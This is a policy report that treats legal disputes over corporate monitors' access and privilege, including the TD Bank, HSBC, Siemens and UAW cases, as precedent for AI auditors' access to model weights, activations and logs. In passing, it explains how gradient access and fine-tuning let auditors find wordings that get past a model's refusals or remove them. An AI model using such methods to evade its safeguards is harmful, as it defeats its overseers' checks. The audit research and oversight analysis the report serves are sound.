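# Corporate monitors' access to information and privilege disputes as precedent for AI auditors' access to model internals

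## What corporate monitors and AI auditors are, and what access means for each

A corporate monitor is an independent outsider who examines and reports on an organisation's conduct under a settlement, court order or contract. An AI auditor is an independent third party that checks an AI developer's systems, practices or claims. Both get most of their information from the organisation they are examining. Their access consists of the documents, systems and people they can actually reach, which can be much less than they were promised.

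### Monitors, and who chooses and pays them

Courts were the first to use monitors. In 1981, a federal court in Texas concluded that the state's prisons were inflicting cruel and unusual punishment, and it appointed a special master and several monitors to see that the prisons carried out its decree. *The Monitor-“Client” Relationship* (Root, 2014) treats such people as agents of the court, distinct from the corporate compliance monitor, whom a company agrees to hire when it settles with the government. For example, in May 2013 the French oil company Total agreed to a three-year monitor and a $245.2 million penalty after US prosecutors accused it of making unlawful payments to win Iranian oil contracts.

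According to *Compliance Monitors*, a set of training slides from the law firm Gibson Dunn, a monitor usually inspects documents, visits sites, interviews employees, tests the company's policies and writes reports for the company and the government. At the end, the monitor certifies whether the compliance programme is reasonably designed and implemented, but does not guarantee that nobody will break the law again. The Department of Justice is the best-known user of monitors, but the US securities, competition and environmental regulators and the World Bank also impose them.

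As acting deputy attorney general, Morford (2008) set out the Justice Department's basic principles for monitors in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*. He wrote that a monitor is an agent of neither the company nor the government. The monitor has no mandate to investigate historical misconduct, though understanding it may inform the monitor's view of the company's reforms. This leaves plenty of room for argument, because a company can call an old investigation file history and a monitor can reply that the file shows whether the reforms work.

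The company pays the monitor and usually has a large say in who is chosen. As head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, Galeotti (2025) set out the division's selection procedure in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*. The company nominates three to five candidates and names its favourite. Prosecutors interview the candidates, may ask for others, and recommend one to a standing committee. The company must certify that it will not employ the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. Other authorities choose the monitor themselves. In 2015, for example, New York's financial regulator picked the monitor for the German bank Commerzbank in its sole discretion.

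Galeotti also requires a cap on the monitor's hourly rates and has prosecutors approve a cost estimate before each phase of the work. A budget limits access because a monitor may have the right to read a million documents but only enough money to read ten thousand.

### Who can enforce access

The monitorship agreement sets a monitor's mandate, access and reporting duties. It may be a court decree, an engagement letter or an attachment to a settlement, and its legal form determines where the monitor can seek help if the company refuses access.

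In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file charges and drop them later if the company keeps its terms. The agreement goes to a court, but Root found that judges usually give these monitorships only cursory approval, so prosecutors hold the real power. In October 2021 the Justice Department told Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, that it had breached its DPA by failing to provide certain documents and factual information. Because the charges are still on file, prosecutors can pursue them after a breach. A non-prosecution agreement is similar to a DPA, but prosecutors file no charges and no judge sees the agreement.

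A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order and can interpret and enforce. In a decree over emissions at the oil refiner Citgo, according to Gibson Dunn, the government's decision on informal disputes was final unless the company took the matter to court. A judge may have little interest in using this power. In 2004, the insurer American International Group (AIG) agreed, in a court-approved settlement with the securities regulator, to let an independent consultant review its past transactions. Years later, a reporter sought the consultant's reports, and an appeals court ruled that they were not judicial records. It wrote that nothing suggested the trial court had "cared a whit about the results" so long as AIG began the review.

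A private engagement letter is an ordinary contract between the organisation and the outsider. No prosecutor enforces it, and a court gets involved only if one side sues. An outsider who is refused access can argue, resign, or record the refusal in the report if the letter allows it. The organisation refusing access is usually also paying the outsider. When a developer voluntarily hires an AI auditor, the auditor works on these terms.

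### What lawyers can keep back

Many disputes over monitors' access concern documents that lawyers wrote or received. Attorney-client privilege is the right to keep communications confidential if they were made to get or give legal advice. It covers, for example, an export manager's email asking the company's lawyer whether a payment to a customs official is legal.

The leading American case on attorney-client privilege for companies is the Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976, accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had made payments to foreign officials to secure government business. Upjohn's general counsel sent the company's foreign managers a confidential questionnaire, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other people. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then demanded the questionnaires and interview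 notes. A lower court had confined the privilege to the senior people who direct a company's response to legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because lawyers often need information that only middle-ranking or junior employees have, and it held that the employees' answers were privileged.

The privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. In Upjohn, the IRS could still ask the same employees what they had done, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them. The Supreme Court quoted a Wisconsin ruling that "a party cannot conceal a fact merely by revealing it to his lawyer". So a monitor who cannot read an interview memo can still interview the witness. Interviews may be a poor substitute, however. The government complained that Upjohn's witnesses were scattered across the globe and that the company had forbidden employees to answer questions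 it considered irrelevant, but the Court still found the government's case for obtaining the lawyers' notes too weak.

A lawyer's notes do not become available merely because they contain facts, though litigants sometimes read the distinction that way. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn’s Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who relied on the distinction when she asked for the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated her claim.

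Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation, such as a lawyer's memo on the weak points of a witness before an expected trial. Opponents can sometimes obtain this material by showing that they have a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. In Root's example, a client gathers incriminating documents for a lawyer and then destroys the originals, so the other side could obtain the lawyer's copies. Notes that reveal a lawyer's own thinking get much stronger protection.

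Waiver is the loss of a privilege or protection, typically by showing the material to an outsider. If a company gives a monitor its lawyers' report on a bribery scheme, a shareholder suing the company may be able to demand the same report. The monitor counts as an outsider here. Morford wrote that the monitor is not the company's attorney and that the company may not seek legal advice from the monitor, and Gibson Dunn warns that a monitor's access to privileged information may operate as a waiver. Work-product protection is harder to lose, since a company usually loses it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes an adversary likely to obtain it.

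Prosecutors once tried to avoid this by contract. Their 2004 agreement with InVision Technologies, a maker of airport screening machines, provided that any privilege over the monitor's work would apply against everyone except the Justice Department and the securities regulator. Most federal appeals courts reject that idea, known as selective waiver, and the clause eventually disappeared from settlements. A federal statute does allow it for banks, which keep the privilege against third parties when they give privileged papers to their regulators. Root proposes a statutory privilege for monitorships as well, arguing that people will not speak frankly to a monitor without one. She acknowledges the objection that a monitor protecting a privilege might end up shielding the company's misconduct.

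A federal court can issue a non-waiver order in a single case under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. *Public Law 110–322* (2008) added Rule 502. The order provides that disclosure connected with the litigation before the court is not a waiver, in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding. In *Chevron v. Weinberg Group*, a magistrate judge used such an order to let the defendant deliberately produce documents it considered privileged. Crowell & Moring's *Court Invokes FRE 502(d) to Permit Intentional Production of Privileged Materials Without Waiver* (2012) records the judge's dismay that the defendant had only "just now discovered" the rule, after two years of fighting that it might have prevented. The order requires a federal judge with a pending case, which neither a non-prosecution agreement nor an engagement letter provides.

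A privilege log lists each withheld document and the ground for withholding it. An entry might read "email, general counsel to finance director, 3 March 2024, legal advice on customs payments". The other side can contest the claim without seeing the email. American civil procedure does not require a log as such, but Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) calls logs the primary way parties meet their duty to describe what they withhold. Since 1 December 2025, parties have also had to discuss at the start of discovery (the exchange of evidence) how they will meet that duty. These rules apply to lawsuits. A monitor gets a log only if the monitorship agreement or a judge requires one, and without it may not know how much has been withheld.

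Foreign law can block access to documents that privilege doesn't cover. A blocking statute forbids sending certain information to foreign authorities outside official channels. A company under such a law may have to send a monitor's report through its own government before American prosecutors can read it.

### What there is to see inside an AI developer

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets these weights by training the model on text, images and other examples, called training data. At each step, a program measures the model's error on some examples and calculates the gradient, which gives how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly. The program then replaces each weight *w* with *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size, repeating this many times. Fine-tuning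 is further training, usually much shorter, on examples chosen to change how a finished model behaves.

When somebody uses the model, the weights turn the request into a series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then into a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights and activations are the model internals. Deployment logs record what users and AI agents asked of the model and what it answered or did.

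Researchers who study AI audits classify access by what it lets the auditor do. Suppose a developer states that its model refuses to help people break into computer networks. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the model and see its outputs. The auditor can try a thousand break-in requests and count the refusals, but a wording that wasn't tried might still work. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as output probabilities or some activations. With output probabilities, the auditor can tell a refusal that was 99 per cent likely from one that was 55 per cent likely.

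White-box access lets an auditor work with the model's weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. With gradients, finding a wording that gets past the model's refusals takes much less guesswork, because the auditor can calculate which changes to the request are most likely to raise the chance of a helpful answer, make them and repeat. The auditor can also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples to learn how easily someone who obtained the weights could remove the refusals.

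Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and used the model, including code, training data, internal test results, and deployment records. With it, the auditor can find out whether the company's own testers or customers had already got past the refusals. White-box access wouldn't reveal this, because even the full set of weights doesn't show what people have been doing with the model.

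### Comparing the two

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of the most advanced developers as third-party verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and cites the track record of other industries as a reason not to trust companies to check their own work. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that letting developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. It would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have their own money at stake. Corporate monitors have a milder form of the same conflict, since the company draws up the shortlist. Both works compare AI audits with auditing and private regulation in general. The argument from disputes over monitors' access to rules for access to model internals is this report's own.

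The monitor precedent fits outside-the-box access best, because a developer's test reports and logs are company records much like the ones monitors ask for. Privilege law's distinction between facts and communications carries over fairly directly. An existing test score is a fact, and sending it to the legal department does not make it privileged, while a lawyer's advice on what the score means for the company's liability is a communication. A test that lawyers commissioned for an expected lawsuit would be harder to classify. The precedent fits weights worst, because they are not a communication with anybody. A developer that wants to withhold them has to argue from trade secrecy or security, and a non-waiver order would not protect them.

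Four questions apply to every case, whether the outsider is a monitor or an AI auditor: what access was promised, what was withheld and why, who decided, and how the withholding affected the conclusions the outsider could reach. The stated reason for withholding matters because each reason has its own remedy. Who decided matters because a prosecutor, a judge and a paying client have different reasons to press for more access. The effect on the conclusions is the hardest to establish. A monitor who never sees a lawyer's summary of witness interviews may lose nothing if the witnesses can still be interviewed. If they have left and the summary is the only account of what happened, the monitor has to narrow the certification or decline to give it.

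## The Justice Department's standard monitorship agreement

In October 2024 TD Bank, the American subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money and to break the laws that require banks to monitor for it. *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case, reports that the bank left about $18.3 trillion in transactions, or 92 per cent of its volume, out of its automated monitoring system between January 2018 and April 2024. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, one of them with the help of five employees. The settlement included $1.8 billion in penalties and a monitor for three years.

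A 13-page attachment to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) with the bank sets out the monitor's powers and duties. Its main parts appeared in earlier settlements. The German engineering group Siemens, which settled under the US foreign-bribery law in 2008, had a monitor who wrote yearly work plans, reports and certifications, and HSBC's 2012 money-laundering settlement kept the monitor's reports from the public.

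TD Bank is a good test of these terms because it had already failed to disclose information to prosecutors. During their investigation, it did not mention a well-known gap that had let it process trillions of dollars a year without monitoring since at least 2008. It also did not tell them that another financial company had raised concerns about money laundering to Colombia. Prosecutors cited both omissions when they set the bank's discount for cooperation at 20 per cent.

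### What the monitor may see

The bank must provide "full access to all information, documents, records, facilities, and employees" that the monitor reasonably requests within the mandate. This includes records and staff outside the United States and extends to the bank's parents and subsidiaries. The bank promises only its best efforts to provide access to former employees, agents, contractors and joint-venture partners, since it cannot order them to talk.

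The monitor's authority is subject to applicable law, including bank secrecy, data protection and labour law. These laws could therefore prevent the monitor from seeing an email between two compliance managers in Toronto, even if the promise of access covers it.

The monitor assesses whether the bank is complying with the agreement, and particularly whether its anti-money-laundering programme fixes the deficiencies behind the crimes and reduces the risk of a repeat. The assessment covers the commitment and oversight of the board and senior management, including at the Canadian parent, but not unrelated matters such as how the bank prices mortgages. Within these limits, the monitor may take whatever reasonable steps are necessary "in their view". The review should concentrate on the riskiest businesses and countries, and the monitor may use the bank's own audits and tests where they seem reliable.

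The list of things the bank must give the monitor access to does not include computer systems. They appear six paragraphs later, where the agreement says the monitor should base its conclusions partly on "direct observation of selected procedures and systems", including transaction monitoring, and on analyses, studies and testing of the compliance programme. The software was central to this bank's case. A monitor might watch an employee work through alerts, feed invented transactions into the system to see which ones raise an alert, or read the rules that generate the alerts, and each is a different kind of access. The monitor could probably get all three by reading "testing" and "information" broadly, but would have to argue for it. An AI auditor who accepted the same wording would face the same argument over whether the auditor could examine a model's weights or only run the model.

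As in Morford's 2008 principles, the monitor may develop an understanding of earlier violations but is not meant to investigate them independently. The monitor should rely as far as possible on information that the bank provides. To learn how the gap stayed open for so long, the monitor therefore depends largely on papers from the bank, which had failed to mention the gap to prosecutors.

### The work plan

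Within 60 days of taking the job, the monitor must send the bank and the prosecutors a written plan for the first review. The plan must describe the intended activities with reasonable specificity and include a request for documents. The bank and the prosecutors then have 30 days to comment. If the bank and the monitor disagree about any part of the plan, the prosecutors decide in their sole discretion.

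This is the strongest enforcement mechanism in the attachment, but it works best when the monitor knows what to ask for. A new monitor may not know, for example, that a spreadsheet of suppressed alerts exists. At least two more reviews follow the first, each with its own plan, so the monitor can follow up on what it learned the year before.

Each review ends in a written report with recommendations. The bank must adopt them or, if it considers one unlawful, impractical or too expensive, propose another way to reach the same goal. After the last review the monitor decides whether to certify the compliance programme. If the monitor finds it inadequate, prosecutors may declare a breach or extend the monitorship.

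### When the bank wants to withhold something

Suppose the monitor asks for a memo in which the bank's outside lawyers assess why executives left the monitoring gap open, and the bank's general counsel does not want to hand it over.

The bank needs only a "potential claim" of attorney-client privilege or work-product protection to start the withholding procedure. If it objects that some other law forbids disclosure, its belief must be reasonable. The bank must then work with the monitor to resolve the problem to the monitor's satisfaction. It could offer a redacted copy, or the budget papers and committee minutes that the lawyers drew on. It could also make the executives available for interview, since the privilege does not cover the underlying facts. The agreement doesn't list acceptable substitutes, so the two sides have to work them out themselves.

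If the bank and the monitor can't agree, the monitor may request written notice. The bank must then promptly send the monitor and the prosecutors a general description of what it is withholding and the legal basis for doing so. An entry such as "outside counsel's assessments of transaction monitoring, attorney-client privilege" would probably be enough, and it might cover one memo or several hundred, whereas a privilege log lists each document. The bank has to give notice only if the monitor requests it, so prosecutors may never hear about a disagreement that the monitor drops.

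Once they have the notice, prosecutors may consider requesting the memo themselves under the bank's general duty to cooperate, which is in the main plea agreement. The terms there are stricter, because the bank must give prosecutors a log of any information it refuses to provide and must establish that its objection is valid. But the duty to cooperate is also subject to valid claims of privilege and work-product protection. If the memo really is privileged, prosecutors have no more right to it than the monitor had, and the procedure provides no further way to obtain it.

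Under a separate paragraph on bad faith, the monitor must immediately tell the prosecutors if the bank, or anyone working for it, withholds information the monitor needs and the monitor believes there is no just cause. The monitor must also address the failure in the next report. The same applies if there are signs that bank staff have intentionally withheld relevant information from law enforcement or regulators. If senior management may be involved, the monitor has grounds to go to the prosecutors without telling the bank. Nobody at the bank may retaliate.

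### What the agreement does not settle

The bank bears the burden of proving a privilege claim, but the monitor attachment does not name anyone to rule on whether the claim is valid. Prosecutors have the final say on the work plan and can take a refused recommendation into account when they judge the bank's compliance, but on privilege they may only "consider whether to make a further request". TD Bank's case is on a federal court's docket, so a judge could presumably decide the question if one side raised it. A company with a non-prosecution agreement would have no pending case in which to raise it.

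The prosecutors do have leverage, because they can extend the monitorship from three years to the end of the five-year agreement at their sole discretion. A bank that wants its monitor gone on time therefore has a reason to compromise, even over a document it could lawfully withhold. It is hard to know how often this works, because these negotiations happen in private.

Delay may help the bank, though, because a dispute that lasts five months can outlast the review it concerns. The attachment sets deadlines in days for almost everything else, but for privilege disputes the only deadline is that the notice must be prompt. The monitor has 150 days to finish the first review and 120 for each of the next two, and can extend them only with the prosecutors' written approval. If every stage takes its full time, the third report arrives 840 days into a monitorship of about 1,095.

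If the bank shares the memo, the attachment also has no clause to preserve the privilege against other people, such as shareholders who are suing, and no provision for a non-waiver order. The bank and the monitor agree that they have no attorney-client relationship, so the bank would be showing its lawyers' advice to an outsider. A cautious general counsel could therefore refuse to share the memo even if they wanted the monitor to have it.

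Withholding information can also affect the certification. The monitor has to report a withholding that seems unjustified, but has no duty to report one that seems justified. A monitor who accepts that the lawyers' memo is privileged could therefore certify the programme without mentioning it. The monitor may describe the gap or qualify the conclusion, and a careful one presumably would, but prosecutors reading a clean certificate can't assume that the monitor saw everything relevant.

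### Who may read the monitor's reports

The monitor sends each report to the bank's governing body and to the prosecutors at the same time. The reports "shall remain non-public" unless the bank and the monitor agree in writing to release them or the law requires disclosure. Prosecutors can also disclose a report without the bank's consent if they decide, in their sole discretion, that doing so would further their duties.

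Members of the public have tried to get monitors' reports from the courts and from the Justice Department. The leading case on getting them from the courts began with HSBC's five-year deferred prosecution agreement of December 2012. Drug traffickers had laundered about $881 million through the bank's American arm, and HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and accept a monitor. The parties needed a judge to suspend the 70-day deadline for a criminal trial. Judge John Gleeson did so in July 2013, but he also claimed the power to supervise the agreement, writing that "a pending federal criminal case is not window dressing", and ordered quarterly updates.

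In April 2015 one of these updates gave the monitor's view that HSBC was acting in good faith but moving too slowly in some respects, and that senior managers in one business had not cooperated properly with internal compliance reviews. Gleeson then ordered the government to file the monitor's full report. The government filed it under seal, arguing that publication would weaken the monitor's work and show criminals the gaps in HSBC's controls. An AI developer could make a similar argument against publishing an auditor's report on how to get past a model's refusals.

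That November, Hubert Dean Moore Jr., a member of the public, wrote to Judge Gleeson that the report might bear on a complaint he had made about HSBC to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Gleeson treated the letter as a motion to unseal and granted it in part. He ordered the report released with redactions, kept five of its six appendices sealed, and put the release on hold for an appeal.

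The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed Gleeson in *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017). The public has a presumptive right to see a judicial document, meaning one that is relevant and useful to the court's own work. Gleeson had argued that he needed the report to supervise the DPA. The appeals court held that he had no such role unless someone showed impropriety, because the Constitution leaves the decision to prosecute to the executive. A judge approving a DPA checks that it gives the company a genuine chance to prove its good conduct and is not a way to evade the trial deadline. Moore also argued that a court would eventually need the report, either to dismiss the charges or to try HSBC for a breach. The appeals court called this speculation and declined to treat the report as a judicial document in advance.

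In earlier cases where judges did have a supervisory role, the same court had ruled that such reports were judicial documents. One was a progress report by a court officer investigating union corruption under a consent decree. Others were by consultants checking conditions in the jails of Erie County, New York, under a settlement that required them to file with the court. So a company under a consent decree faces a judge who can enforce access, but it also runs a greater risk that the public will read what the monitor found. The HSBC ruling concerned a DPA, and it does not directly settle whether a monitor's report is a judicial document after a guilty plea like TD Bank's.

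The court also noted that Moore could ask the Justice Department for the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone obtain a federal agency's records unless an exemption applies. It did not say whether one would apply to the report.

### The Siemens papers

100Reporters, a non-profit group of investigative journalists, had already taken that route. In 2013 it requested the records of the Siemens monitorship, in which Theo Waigel had spent four years reviewing the company's compliance and made more than 150 recommendations. The Justice Department refused, and the group sued. During the case the department released two videos and about 500 pages, many of them redacted, and withheld six videos and 4,293 pages in full. The judge then read one year's work plan and report in private to test the department's reasons for withholding records.

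In *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (June 2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the department had withheld too much. The ruling depended on two exemptions from disclosure. One covers confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from a company. The other covers records of an agency's internal deliberations, if they predate a decision and reflect the discussion that led to it.

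The judge found that the work plans were mostly general accounts of what the monitor had done and would do next, and not full of business detail as the department and Siemens had described them. One plan, for instance, said that he had reviewed some 10,000 documents totalling about 140,000 pages. The only commercial information was a section with figures on Siemens' business in particular countries and a paragraph of purchasing data elsewhere, which the judge noted in passing. The deliberation exemption did not cover the final plans, because each recorded a decision already made about how the monitor would proceed, but drafts and comments on them could stay secret.

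The department could withhold most of the content of the yearly reports because they contained the monitor's opinions and recommendations, which prosecutors used when deciding whether Siemens was keeping its agreement. It had to release passages on good practice at companies in general. The exemption for deliberations did not cover Siemens' own training materials, though the commercial exemption still could.

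To reach this result, the court had to treat the monitor as something like the department's own consultant, so that his papers counted as internal to the government. This fits poorly with Morford's principle that a monitor is an agent of neither side. The court did not treat the company's board the same way, because the board was looking after its own interests, so the department could not use the deliberation exemption for the board's correspondence.

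### How fear of disclosure affects access

The judge also wanted the reports protected because companies give monitors full access on the condition that the information stays confidential. If companies expect sensitive material to get out, he wrote, "they are unlikely to provide it." Prosecutors would then have to make decisions with worse information. The reasons for secrecy stated in TD Bank's agreement also include the concern that publication could discourage cooperation.

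The evidence for this claim is weaker than its confident wording suggests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on sworn statements in which Justice Department and securities officials, who were defending the secrecy of the papers, predicted how companies would behave. In an earlier round of the case, the parties had also agreed that Siemens gave up the information involuntarily, because its settlement required it to. A company with a duty to provide full access isn't free to stop because it is worried about disclosure.

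A company can be less forthcoming without openly breaching the agreement. It can claim privilege over borderline documents or argue that a request falls outside the monitor's mandate. Its staff can answer only the exact question asked, or explain a problem in a meeting without writing it down. These tactics are hard for a monitor to detect, and companies are more tempted to use them when more people may eventually read the answers. Siemens marked some of its submissions as confidential under FOIA, and one internal presentation was stamped "for internal use only".

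Corporate lawyers took the 2018 ruling seriously. The next day, the law firm Weil (2018) told its clients that companies until recently could presume that what they gave a monitor would stay confidential. Inside Government Contracts' *Monitoring the Monitor* (2018) pointed to precautions for keeping monitorship documents protected. Siemens lost little in practice, because the judge allowed the department to withhold so much of the reports. Waiver is probably the greater danger for most companies, because a court that finds waiver can give a plaintiff the lawyers' memo itself, while a FOIA requester gets a redacted work plan.

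### The May 2025 rules on when to impose a monitor

These terms matter only if prosecutors ask for a monitor, and since May 2025 they have had more reasons not to. Galeotti's memorandum, which applies to the Criminal Division, replaced guidance from 2009, 2018 and 2023. It kept Morford's two broad considerations from 2008: a monitor's potential benefits for the company and the public, and the cost and disruption to the company's operations. It repeated that prosecutors should never use a monitor as a punishment.

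Prosecutors must now weigh four factors, the first of which is the risk that the company will repeat a crime that significantly affects US interests. Galeotti's examples include sanctions evasion, healthcare fraud, tariff evasion and crimes that help drug cartels. In a memorandum of the same day, *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, Galeotti (2025) listed the elimination of cartels among the division's current efforts. His examples include foreign bribery only where it significantly affects US interests, which might make a monitor harder to justify in a case like Siemens'.

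Prosecutors also ask whether a regulator already supervises the company well enough, how good its compliance programme and culture are at the time of the settlement, and whether it has tested its controls and can keep testing them. TD Bank would probably still get a monitor under these rules. It had helped move drug money, its regulators had already acted against it in 2013 over weak controls, and its fixes were incomplete and not fully tested when it settled.

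A company can improve its chances of avoiding a monitor by hiring its own consultants or auditors before it settles, since prosecutors will consider whether they make a monitor unnecessary. Galeotti also points out that company leaders must personally certify the compliance programme at the end of a settlement, with or without a monitor. A consultant hired instead of a monitor has only the rights the company wrote into the contract, whereas a monitor is entitled to full access and must report obstruction to prosecutors.

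When prosecutors impose a monitor, they must fit the mandate to the misconduct and keep the cost in proportion to the seriousness of the crime, the profits of the business involved, and the company's size and risk. Besides the cap on hourly rates, the monitor must submit a budget for the whole monitorship with the first work plan, including the size of the team and the expected hours. To exceed an approved estimate, the monitor must show that the extra work is necessary and get written permission. An unexpected dispute over documents could therefore send the monitor back to prosecutors twice, once for help getting access and once for permission to spend more on reviewing the documents.

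The company, the monitor and the government must also meet at least twice a year. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) counts these meetings and the budget limits among the most notable changes. Galeotti presents the meetings partly as a guard against monitors who overreach. He adds that prosecutors should not necessarily take a company's objections as a sign that it is careless about compliance, and that companies should not treat a monitor's appropriate requests as an intrusion by default. The meetings could also help a monitor when the company is stalling, since both would have to explain themselves to prosecutors together.

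The memorandum barely addresses the wording on access. Its list of what every monitorship agreement should contain covers the monitor's qualifications, selection, replacement, responsibilities, scope, term and pay, but not a right to documents or a procedure for privilege claims. Those clauses remain in use because prosecutors keep including them, and a future settlement could weaken them without departing from the policy.

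The memorandum also has no rule for monitorships already under way, but prosecutors have been willing to reconsider them. Bloomberg Law's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025) reported in September that the cryptocurrency exchange was in talks to drop the monitor from its $4.3 billion money-laundering settlement, and described this as the latest sign of a softer approach to independent oversight. As of late 2026 there seems to be no public count of the monitors the Criminal Division has imposed since the new rules, so it is hard to tell how far the rules have reduced the use of monitors or whether the remaining monitors have narrower mandates.

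## The United Auto Workers: a court orders privileged documents handed to the monitor

TD Bank's monitorship agreement doesn't say who rules on disputed privilege claims. The monitor of the United Auto Workers (UAW), the American car workers' union, could take such a dispute to a judge because he works under a consent decree. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ordered the union to hand over almost everything immediately, privileged or not, and to leave arguments about who else could see it until later (*Order Granting in Part Monitor’s Motion to Enforce Consent Decree*, 16 December 2024).

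### The decree and the non-waiver order

The government sued the union in December 2020, after a corruption scandal. Union leaders had taken kickbacks for steering contracts, embezzled more than $1.5 million, and accepted money from Chrysler and other employers to go easy on them in negotiations. More than a dozen officials pleaded guilty. The union and the government had already agreed on a settlement, which Judge Lawson entered as a consent decree on 29 January 2021, initially for six years. That May he appointed Neil Barofsky, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, as monitor. The firm billed the union more than $25 million between 2021 and 2025, according to *The War on the UAW* (Fanger, 2026).

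Barofsky has much more power than TD Bank's monitor. He investigates past and present misconduct, oversees the union's elections, and can bring disciplinary charges against its officers. For this purpose he has "the right and authority" of the union's president and its International Executive Board. A separate adjudications officer decides the charges. Barofsky must stay out of collective bargaining (the union's negotiations with employers over pay and conditions) unless his involvement is necessary to eliminate fraud, corruption or illegal conduct.

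The clauses on documents are less clear than TD Bank's promise of full access. Paragraph 37 lets the monitor demand any document for use in a disciplinary hearing, but it doesn't mention the investigation that comes first. Paragraph 55 bars him from meetings, or parts of meetings, that attorney-client privilege protects or that concern bargaining strategy. Neither paragraph covers privileged documents in the union's files.

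In 2021 the union asked for a non-waiver order, which would let it give the monitor privileged documents without losing the privilege against others. Lawson granted the order on 11 August without opposition. It required the union to tell the monitor which documents it considered privileged when it gave them to him. Because of the order, when the union and the monitor had a dispute three years later, the union could no longer argue that showing him its lawyers' advice would expose that advice to anyone who sued it.

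### What the monitor asked for in 2024

Between February and July 2024, Barofsky opened several investigations into members of the board. The president, Shawn Fain, accused the secretary-treasurer, Margaret Mock, of blocking valid expense claims and threatening to refuse others unless board members voted her way. Mock said that Fain had led the board to strip her of authority because she had objected to improper spending. Rich Boyer, a vice-president, alleged that Fain had taken the Stellantis (Chrysler's owner) department away from him because he would not do favours for Fain's fiancée and her sister. Barofsky also investigated whether a regional director had charged personal expenses to a union credit card.

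The union found between 10,000 and more than 100,000 electronic records responsive to each of Barofsky's requests. It wanted its lawyers to review them all before he saw any and remove anything that was privileged or revealed bargaining strategy. In June 2024 Barofsky reported that he had received about 2,600 of more than 116,000 records, and that most of those 2,600 came after the union saw a draft of his report. The union replied in July that it had produced about 70,000 documents by then, according to ArcaMax's *UAW's court filing highlights tension with federal monitor*.

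According to the union's lawyer, the union had produced almost 185,000 documents, or 2 million pages, by the November hearing, with fewer than 600 redacted. ArcaMax's *Judge orders UAW officials to produce records* reports that he described text messages from Fain's phone, which the union had requested from the service provider, as the only documents still withheld. By these figures, the union had redacted about a third of one per cent of the documents, so the dispute was at least as much about delay as about secrecy. But a few hundred documents can matter in an investigation of a few officials, and Barofsky couldn't judge their importance without reading them.

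### The arguments

The union went to court first, on 3 July, asking Lawson to "clarify" the decree. It relied mainly on paragraph 55, reasoning that if the monitor may not listen to a lawyer advising the board, he has no right to privileged documents either. This argument has some force, because the ban on attending would achieve little if he could read a full account of the meeting afterwards. The union also argued that the decree gave him powers only to bring charges, and that until he did so, he would depend on voluntary cooperation.

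On practical grounds, the union objected that the search was far too broad, and its lawyer called the request "a takeover of the UAW’s computer and email systems". The search applied 50 terms, some as ordinary as "picket sign", to the files of 21 officials, staff and outside lawyers. The union said most of the results were unrelated to the allegations but included its most sensitive legal and bargaining papers.

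Barofsky filed his own motion five days later, asking for immediate access to everything regardless of privilege. Paragraph 27 of the decree gives him the powers of a person appointed under Rule 66 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which concerns receivers. A receiver is someone a court appoints to take control of an organisation's property and often to manage it. Some courts have let receivers waive the organisation's privilege. Barofsky argued that he, like a receiver, could act in place of the union's leaders and waive its privilege himself. The Justice Department largely supported him.

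### Why the monitor largely won

Judge Lawson did not find the receiver argument "particularly compelling". Rule 66 doesn't list a receiver's powers, which come from the order appointing the receiver. The union was also not in receivership, so Lawson had to find the answer in the rest of the decree.

Lawson based the monitor's access on the clauses that give the monitor the president's and the board's authority to bring charges. Under the union's constitution, the president and the board can investigate complaints of misconduct and collect the records they need. The union could not cite a rule that barred its president from reading its privileged files. If a union lawyer had written a memo on whether Fain could lawfully demote Mock, Fain could have read it as president, so Barofsky could read it too. Lawson rejected the distinction between bringing charges and investigating as contrary to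 common sense, because a monitor can't tell whether a charge is justified until he has seen the evidence.

The judge also drew on *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about who controls a bankrupt company's attorney-client privilege. The Court gave control to the trustee who takes over the company rather than to its former managers, who could use the privilege to hide their own fraud. The other side had argued that a trustee could investigate without controlling the privilege, since it doesn't protect communications made to plan or commit a fraud, but to use that exception the trustee must first produce some evidence of fraud, which may be in the privileged files. Lawson thought the UAW's leaders were in a similar position, because they could obstruct an investigation into their own conduct if they kept control of the legal files.

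The comparison is imperfect because a bankruptcy trustee replaces the managers, whereas Fain was still running the union. Lawson had just explained that Barofsky was not a receiver, and the decree gives Barofsky the president's authority only to bring charges, not to run the union. However, Lawson also gave him less than a trustee gets under *Weintraub*. Barofsky may read the privileged documents, but the union keeps the privilege and can still assert it against everyone else. This limit makes the ruling easier to defend, because the monitor needed the information but didn't need to control what the union told other people.
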